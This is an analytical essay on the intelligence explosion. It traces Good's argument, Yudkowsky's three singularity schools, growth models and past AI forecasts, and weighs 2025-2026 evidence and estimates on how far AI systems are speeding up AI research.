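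The philosopher Max More accepted that technology would continue to accelerate and that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. He argued that even a very fast thinker would have to wait for experiments and get help from slower people and organisations, so large improvements in intelligence might take decades or centuries. His views are consistent because accelerating progress and the intelligence explosion are different claims.

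In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that runaway positive feedback defined the Singularity, and he applied the name both to a slow loop between technology and intelligence and to an AI that rewrites itself in a fraction of a second. He did not yet separate the intelligence explosion from accelerating progress, but in 2007 he complained about people who mixed such ideas together.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

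In the essay that contains the Deep Blue argument, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools and gave a core claim and a strong claim for each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so people underestimate how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date future technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
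| Event horizon | Greater-than-human minds will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size | I. J. Good and Yudkowsky himself |

He argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a machine surpasses human intelligence in 2049, and a forecaster extends Moore's law from there to 2099. At one doubling every two years, computers become about 34 million times as powerful over that period. But if the new machines take over the design work, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, they pass that level within four years. And if nobody can predict what greater minds will do, the forecaster has no basis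 for either forecast.

Yudkowsky called the event horizon the original meaning of "singularity" because Vinge coined the term. This is only partly right. Vinge did stress how little people could know about what would follow, but in 2001 he said he shared that point with von Neumann. In 1993 he also praised Good for capturing "the essence of the runaway", which places him in the intelligence explosion school as well as the event horizon school.

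The Extropians, a movement of technological optimists, had defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky also considered this definition and objected that nothing follows from it. Every growth process that eventually levels off has a fastest moment, so the existence of one is not evidence about whether machines will design other machines.

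### What the growth models left out

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), by Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed mathematical models ranging from rough sketches to detailed theories of economic growth. The models suggested that even slightly increasing returns, in which a larger economy or body of knowledge grows at a faster rate, usually lead to radical growth. Likewise, in the equation d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^*p*, any *p* above 1 produces a finite-time singularity.

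Sandberg concluded, however, that there was "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Yudkowsky quotes and endorses this conclusion in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Economists had written formulas for sharp increases in growth, but hardly anyone had tried to model smarter agents that produce still smarter ones. Even Solomonoff's equations have terms for the size of a research community and the price of computing power, but none for how intelligent each researcher is.

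Later writers had a practical reason to separate the intelligence explosion from accelerating progress. While both were called the "singularity", a reader could think that a well-developed theory of economic growth supported Good's argument, even though its mathematics did not include the step from one mind to a better one. Yudkowsky therefore stated that the intelligence explosion "is not the same thesis as a general economic or technological speedup".

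Other writers kept the word "singularity" but narrowed its meaning. The philosopher David Chalmers published a long analysis of the singularity in 2010. In his later reply to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*, he defined a singularity as an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. He distinguished this from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers let machine researchers design the next faster computers sooner. The two could reinforce each other, but either could happen alone.

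The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed this distinction in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), using a thought experiment about a society of minds that live inside a computer simulation. If the computer's speed doubles, the minds and their surroundings all run twice as fast, so the inhabitants notice nothing unless they look outside, where events appear to have slowed down. An outsider sees them make twice as many discoveries a year, but none of them is more intelligent than before.

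Vinge had touched on the same difference in 1993. He called a human-equivalent mind that ran very fast "weakly superhuman", but doubted that speed alone could take a mind to a higher level. He used a dog as an example, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

The distinction between speed and intelligence is not always clear, since a person who has a year to think about a problem will often find a better answer than one who has a day. When a problem needs only more time, an outsider can see the same result from extra speed as from extra intelligence. But extra speed would not help with a problem that a mind could not solve in any amount of time, while extra intelligence might.

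By 2012, defenders of the intelligence explosion were stating which popular assumptions their arguments did not need. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote in *Intelligence Explosion* that they did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that technological trends would be exponential, or even that progress in AI would accelerate. IEET's 2011 essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* accepted that people could sensibly use "intelligence explosion" more broadly, but reserved the term for the phase Good had described. It also pointed out that Good's idea was mainly about how the explosion begins, with a human-level machine soon leading to one well beyond human level. Good had said much less about how far or how fast the process would then go.

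### One claim at a time

Later writers separated accelerating progress, the intelligence explosion and the unpredictability claim mainly because each can be true while the other two are false.

The best case for accelerating progress is Hanson's 1998 economic model of emulations, which are computer copies of scanned human brains. If an emulation can do a human's work, anyone who buys a computer also gets a skilled worker, and the workforce can grow as fast as factories make computers. Yudkowsky summarises the result as a world economy that doubles in a matter of months. This growth doesn't require any emulation to be smarter than the person it was copied from, or to design a better mind. An economist could still forecast a good deal about such an economy, as Hanson did.

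An intelligence explosion could happen during a long technological slump. Suppose computer chips have not improved for thirty years, and a program running on existing machines learns to write a better version of itself. After a hundred rounds of rewriting, it is far more intelligent than any human. The world outside the laboratory changes little in the meantime, because building factories and running medical trials take as long as ever. If the builders gave the program a simple aim and it kept that aim, people could predict roughly what it would try to do.

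The unpredictability claim could be true without fast growth of any kind. For example, people might improve the human brain by selective breeding over several centuries and produce one person far more intelligent than anyone before. If this person gave up science and took over a government, technology could progress at its usual rate and nobody would have to design a better mind, but ordinary people could no longer foresee the decisions that shape their lives.

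These cases are improbable, and in practice the three things might well arrive together. But the cases only have to be possible to show that the claims are logically distinct. Anyone who argues from one claim to another therefore needs a further premise, for instance that the emulations would use their extra working time to design better minds.

### Different evidence

The claims also rest on different evidence. A writer who wants to show that progress is accelerating can use the dates of inventions, the price of computing or the size of the economy, but choosing the measure is difficult. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 exchange, noted that people had watched population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and finally computer memory and speed. He suspected that they always noticed a quantity just before it peaked, when all of history seemed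 to lead up to it.

To judge Good's argument, people also need to know how much additional design ability they would get by reinvesting the design ability they already have. Yudkowsky calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He set out an argument that the returns are poor. For many problems, each equal gain in performance requires several times as much computing as the last, so work *w* might yield an improvement of only log *w*. If *w* is 1,000 units, the improvement is 6.91 units, using natural logarithms. If the machine puts those units back into the work, the improvement is log 1,006.91, which is still 6.91 to two decimal places, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing and there is no explosion.

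Computer chess seems to support this argument, because exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in programs' Elo ratings. Suppose each doubling adds 50 points. Ten doublings then require about a thousand times as much computing and add only 500 points, but by the Elo formula, a program with a 500-point lead would score about 95 per cent against the earlier version. The same results look like diminishing returns or overwhelming superiority, depending on the scale, so chess alone does not settle the matter. Yudkowsky also noted that chess programs' methods had recently improved much faster than their hardware.

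Human evolution seems to be evidence for better returns on improving intelligence. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, one might expect the later step to take much longer. Yudkowsky called his own version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection is very different from engineering, but the argument at least uses evidence about minds, unlike one based on chip prices.

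He used the first nuclear reactor to show why past growth can be a poor guide to future growth. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, and the reaction grows only if *k* is above 1. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago raised *k* to 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

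The reaction grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. The prompt neutrons alone gave a *k* of only 0.9946, so the reaction could not have grown without the delayed ones. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew where to stop because he understood how the atoms behaved. Someone who only extended the graph of past radiation would have had no warning that a little more uranium could make the doubling about a thousand times faster.

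Yudkowsky said he did not mean the uranium example as an argument by analogy, and minds need not behave like uranium. But it shows that people have to know how a process works before they can rely on its past trend to predict its future. All technological progress so far has depended on human designers, whose brains have hardly changed. Past progress may therefore be a bad guide to what would happen without them, though this is not evidence that the returns would be high.

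### When a growth curve fails

The intelligence explosion and accelerating progress rest on different evidence, so refuting a growth curve does not refute Good's argument. World population fell behind von Foerster's formula in the 1990s, but that had no bearing on whether a machine could design a better machine. The end of Moore's law might delay the first ultraintelligent machine, but once it existed it could still improve its own programs. Conversely, even if someone proved that the gains from machine redesign always die away, the economy could still accelerate through larger markets and more robots.

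Separating the two ideas protects Good's argument when a trend breaks, but it also means that a continuing trend supports the argument only as a reason to expect the hardware. Some defenders of the intelligence explosion still wanted support from past growth. Salamon and Bostrom (2011) began their case in *The Intelligence Explosion* with a section on precedents for radical speed-ups. Earlier jumps in growth do show that growth rates can change a lot. But the Industrial Revolution did not require a greater-than-human mind, so it is evidence about speed-ups in general but not much evidence about minds that design minds.

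If the intelligence explosion is separated from accelerating progress, evidence of low returns would still count against Good, for example if better AI systems needed ever more effort for each further improvement in AI. Researchers could hardly measure this in 1965, because no machine then contributed much to designing its successor.

### Kurzweil's single acceleration

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil takes the opposite approach and treats machine intelligence as part of one very long acceleration. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the singularity, this school typically argues that the last 200 years contained more technological revolutions than the previous 20,000. Its members use trends such as Moore's law, internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans to project what engineers will be able to build. According to LessWrong's version of the entry, Kurzweil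 dates the singularity to 2045.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil wrote that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate when the century began. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. If the rate at the end of each decade is applied to the whole decade, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000 years.

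This calculation does not depend on whether humans or machines do the inventing. Kurzweil did consider this question, and he expected machines to take over more and more of the work and human minds to merge with them. He thought that each stage of evolution and technology had used the products of the previous stage to build the next, and that intelligent machines would continue the pattern.

This view has much in its favour. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, so there is no obvious day on which human design ends and machine design begins. Suppose that machines do a share of the design work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. If the machines' share is 50 per cent, design goes twice as fast; at 90 per cent, ten times as fast; and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. An observer would see progress accelerate steadily, with no sharp break between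 ordinary tools and Good's machine.

But on the same figures, as long as people do the last 1 per cent of the work, design can never be more than a hundred times as fast, however intelligent the machines become. Once machines do everything, human speed no longer limits it. Kurzweil may therefore be right that the approach is gradual, even if Good may also be right that something changes when the last human step disappears.

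Hanson gave another reason to expect continuity. If larger economies grow faster, a gain in intelligence acts like an increase in the size of the economy. But that process would have been at work for thousands of years, so the historical trend already includes it. In 2013 Yudkowsky called a similar position "intelligence combustion" and attributed it roughly to Hanson. In this scenario, AI systems gradually take over more of the world's mental work and growth speeds up, but no single system matters much compared with the rest of the world. Good's loop would then exist but would be hard to tell apart from the rest of the economy.

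### Where the line blurs

A recent classification makes it possible to test the distinction on more detailed cases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate three ways in which AI could help to produce more capable AI:

- AI systems write better software for AI, including better methods of training it.
- They design better chips, which existing industry then manufactures.
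- They build more chips, by running and expanding the factories and everything those factories need.

A software intelligence explosion uses only better software. An AI-technology explosion adds better chips, and a full-stack explosion also adds the whole industry that produces them.

The delays differ greatly. New software can be ready as soon as someone has written it and trained a system with it, but a new chip has to be made in a factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Suppose, for illustration, that each round increases capability by 20 per cent, and that a round takes a month for software, a year for chip design and three years for factories. After three years, the software loop alone would have multiplied capability by about 700, the chip-design loop by 1.7 and the factory loop by 1.2. A modest difference in the gain per round would matter much less than these delays.

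A software explosion is the easiest kind of intelligence explosion to distinguish from accelerating progress, because it could happen on existing computers while farms, hospitals and power stations stayed the same. An explosion driven by better chips would fit Good's description even more closely, since he wrote about machines that design machines.

Chip production is harder to classify. If robots build more factories, and the factories make more chips of the same design, those chips can run more copies of the same AI. Ten thousand copies can do far more research than one, as in Solomonoff's milestones, but Good's definition of the explosion excludes this case because no machine has designed a better machine. A large enough population of copies might meet the definition that Muehlhauser and Salamon use, which requires AI systems to become far more capable than humanity as a whole.

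One way to decide such a case is to ask whether growth would continue if the design of the machines could not change. If it would continue much as before, it comes from adding more machines, as in Hanson's economy of emulations, but if it would soon level off, it depended on better minds, as Good supposed. In a full-stack explosion, machines would probably become better and more numerous at once, with better machines designing the factories that make more machines. The question would still make sense, but an economist could not answer it from total output alone.

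The type of explosion would also affect who gained power. A software explosion would favour whoever already controlled a large stock of chips, perhaps a single company, and outsiders might see little of it until it was well advanced. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and factories, which no single company owns, so more countries would take part and more people would see it coming.

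## How have the dated predictions fared?

Good and others predicted a machine as intelligent as a person by various dates before 2005, but none arrived by those dates. Forecasts of computing power were more accurate. The deadlines in Vinge's forecast and the later part of Solomonoff's had not passed as of October 2026.

| Forecaster | Predicted event | Predicted date | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
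| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, range 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | A machine that designs a better one and sets off explosive progress in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by the end of the century | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take 10 years | Missed |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, but he denied saying it |
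| Moravec, 1976 | Brain-level computing power for a million dollars | About 1986 | Missed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | A general theory of problem solving (Milestone B) | 1986 to 2035, more probably 1987 to 2010 | No generally accepted theory |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Machines that read English and work usefully on improving themselves (C and D) | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B | Arguably reached, but without B |
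| Solomonoff, 1985 | Machines that do many times the work of all computer scientists (G) | About 2036, if the programs were ready by 2025 | Open |
| Moravec, 1988 | Brain-level computing power in a supercomputer, then in a personal computer | About 2010, then about 2030 | Both early |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |

### Good's moving date

Muehlhauser collected Good's forecasts. In 1959 Good guessed that the machine would take twenty years to build, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it was built within a century at all. In 1970 he wrote "c. 1994 ± 10". His central date had moved from 1979 to 1994, and the expected wait had grown from twenty years to twenty-four.

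A single miss cannot refute a forecast of "more probable than not". But Good's four forecasts all rested on one belief about how hard the problem was, so they are better counted as one large mistake than as four. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, three years before the end of the century, does not count as a partial success under Good's definition, because an ultraintelligent machine has to surpass people at everything and Deep Blue could only play chess.

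The prediction that *Life* attributed to Minsky failed, whether or not he made it. By the late 1970s he and McCarthy's circle were more careful. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that nobody then alive could have expected to see the forecast fail. In 1981 Minsky quoted a similar range with approval.

### Solomonoff's milestones came out of order

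Solomonoff thought almost everything depended on Milestone B, which had to cover learning, inventing new concepts, storing knowledge and running it all on real computers. Hutter later built AIXI, a mathematical theory of a universal problem solver, partly on Solomonoff's work. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it is incomplete by Solomonoff's definition, and Milestone B did not arrive in the period he thought most likely.

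Engineers still reached Milestone D. They trained very large neural networks, without a general theory of why this works so well, and the resulting language models can take in almost any English text and use much of what it contains. Solomonoff had allowed for something like this when he wrote that people might get a machine "superficially like" the human-level one of Milestone E without a general theory, but he was thinking of Japan's project to combine many expert systems and expected it to run into serious limits.

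Milestone C requires only a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and by 2026 AI companies were reporting that their systems did a good deal of AI research. Milestone E is harder to judge because it requires human-like problem-solving ability only in the fields the machine was built for. There is a strong case that machines have reached it in parts of mathematics and programming. Nobody has demonstrated Milestone F, a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community.

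His equations start in 2025 and reach infinity in about 2036. Computing has become cheaper much faster than he assumed, so if his dates turned out to be too early, hardware would not be the reason.

### Hardware early, minds late

Moravec's 1976 forecast was too optimistic by his own later estimate, since in 1989 he put the fastest supercomputer at a ten-thousandth of the brain's power. His second forecast was too pessimistic. Japan's Earth Simulator passed his figure of 10 trillion operations a second in 2002, eight years early, and graphics cards for home computers passed it by 2017, thirteen years early. A supercomputer reached even his later, higher estimate of 100 trillion by 2005. These machines' ratings count arithmetic operations, which are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions.

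The Earth Simulator, which modelled the climate, had the computing power that Moravec attributed to a human brain, but nobody had a program that would make it think. Two decades passed before language models could hold a conversation on most subjects. So the trend in computing was a fairly good guide to when researchers would have the hardware, but a poor guide to what they could do with it.

Vinge expected a delay of this kind. He thought the software would involve many false starts, and that self-aware machines would probably have to wait for hardware "substantially more powerful" than the brain. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge named calendar dates to keep his own "thirty years" from being counted from a later starting point.

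He wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would come within thirty years, which meant by 2023, but also that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The 2023 deadline has passed without any generally accepted case of such an intelligence, and the 2030 deadline is four years away.

Vinge's wide definition makes the outcome harder to judge. It could include a person working closely with a computer, and a researcher with a 2026 AI system can do things that no unaided person can. But Vinge already thought in 1993 that a person with a good workstation could get top marks on any intelligence test. He did not say the Singularity had happened, so he must have meant a much larger advantage over unaided people.

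He expected computer hardware to level off from the early 2000s if machines could not match the brain. Processor clock speeds did stall in about 2005, but engineers put more processors on each chip and total computing power kept rising, so hardware did not level off in the way he described.

### What two studies of past forecasts found

Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI, then looked up the original sources to read the predictions in context. The context sometimes changed the meaning. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", a claim later writers often quote as hype. But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving machinery or dealing with others face to face.

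According to Muehlhauser, the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see in the medium term, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. A collection of forecasts he examined had only three from 1971 to 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power.

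The collection omits Solomonoff's 1985 paper, perhaps because he gave no single year for a human-level machine, and Muehlhauser found other forecasts that the collectors had missed. About 70 per cent of the collection's 65 forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser drew no strong conclusions from the patterns in the collection.

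*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used a database of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a timeline. It reduced each timeline to a single median date. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging over time. More than a third predicted AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Good's forecasts of 1959, 1962 and 1970 fall in that range, at 20, 16 and 24 years.

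Experts' dates were about as scattered as non-experts', with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. This doesn't quite show that experts were no more accurate, because no prediction had yet come true and there was no correct date to compare them with. Armstrong and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to distrust the experts. Research on expert judgement suggests that people become good at forecasting when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody can practise predicting the first human-level machine in this way.

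Their distinction between two kinds of goal helps explain Moravec's mixed record. Some goals need only steady work and resources, and forecasters can often predict these quite well. Others need new ideas, and hardly anyone can predict when an idea will arrive. Falling computer prices have largely been a matter of steady work and resources, while Good's machine seemed to need new ideas.

Neither study helps much in deciding whether AI is near now. The two are not independent, because both relied on versions of the same collection, which researchers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had assembled. We would also see a history of premature forecasts whether the machine were impossible or merely harder to build than people thought.

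Both studies also credit the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that AI's early successes would not lead smoothly to general intelligence. He was largely right about the methods of the time. Armstrong and colleagues admit that a sensible observer would have trusted the AI researchers instead, because they had built working computers and Dreyfus had no obvious qualifications in the field.

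### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Good and Solomonoff described a loop in which machines do the research that produces better machines. By 2026 the subject was no longer purely theoretical, because AI systems were writing code and running experiments inside the companies that make them. People disagreed about what this meant. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some observers expected fully automated AI research, while others saw only better software tools.

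Tests of what AI systems can do are not enough to decide between these views. On CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can handle, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. These gains are large, but Anthropic itself says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that outsiders need evidence from inside the companies. In practice, that evidence has been the companies' own figures.

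Anthropic estimates that the share of its research that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in the five months to August 2026. The estimate appears in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of a paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Both claims are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind its estimate.

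The share of research that machines do is also different from how much they speed it up. If machines did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74 per cent. It could be smaller if the machines' share includes many experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that waiting for people to review code has already become a limit at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it.

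Direct estimates of the speed-up from AI vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists three. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview gives an estimate of about 4 times. Anthropic also reports that each of its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The first two estimates depend on people's impressions of their own work, and the third counts code, which can grow much faster than knowledge.

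Even a reliable speed-up would not show that Good's loop was running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says of Good's argument that more AI participation in research does not demonstrate a sustained process. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test. Each system in a series must help build a successor that is better at making improvements, meaning that it needs less work for a similar gain or gets a bigger gain from the same resources. Neither Anthropic's share of automated work nor the productivity estimates measure this.

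### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists whose lead author works at METR, tried to estimate the strength of the loop. They asked whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. Their unit of capability is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The loop has three links:

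- More research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which need less computing power to reach the same level. Both effort and efficiency have been growing about threefold a year, so they assume that 1 per cent more effort eventually yields 1 per cent more efficiency.
- More efficient algorithms produce more capable systems. On their figures, a point of capability takes about 15 per cent more efficiency.
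- More capable systems make research more productive. This is the link that nobody has measured well.

For the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent, enough to produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reported gains in engineers' productivity that a one-point gain has raised research productivity by only about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating itself, but they think the effect of each point has been growing and do not rule out that it will reach 15 per cent soon.

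In the series used earlier for Good's argument, the ratio *r* is about 9/15, or 0.6. One point of improvement leads to another 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, so the total approaches 2.5 points. A feedback loop too weak to cause runaway growth can therefore still more than double the effect of people's work.

The estimate is very rough, as they say, and more fragile than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests. They cite estimates of efficiency growth as high as tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model instead of its initial training alone. Using tenfold instead of threefold in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which would mean the loop was already sustaining itself. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster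 than threefold, each unit of it achieves less and the threshold rises.

An acceleration might also be brief or narrow. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. AI might also become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a program can check the results quickly, without getting much better at work that is hard to check. Such a system would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

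### If machines did all the research

Chan, Hinton and their co-authors mainly ask what would happen after full automation. Today a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI systems. According to 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a report on their paper for a Chinese financial news site, they estimate that if AI matched top researchers at about the current running cost, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million of them. They put the return to research effort at about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If that return held after full automation, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that what now takes a year would take five weeks.

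This is more optimistic about returns than the figure of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use, mostly because it addresses a different question. They estimate the current loop, in which people still do much of the work. Under full automation, better algorithms would let the same computers run more AI researchers, so the last link in the loop would be much stronger.

The two ends of the range from 1.2 to 1.9 imply very different rates of acceleration. In the simplest model, research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, and adding researchers does not make each one less productive. The pace of progress is then proportional to efficiency raised to the power 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* now stands for the return to research effort. At *r* = 1, the pace stays constant. At *r* = 1.9, it rises tenfold once efficiency has improved about 130-fold. At *r* = 1.2, the same rise requires a millionfold improvement,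 without the returns falling along the way.

The co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, who know more than outsiders about how these companies work but also have an interest in how important the companies seem. They acknowledge that hardware limits, research tasks that resist automation, and diminishing returns could each slow or prevent the explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

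They want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require the companies to report how much research they have automated, how fast their systems are improving and how they divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues ask for much of the same information, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell how close the loop is to sustaining itself.
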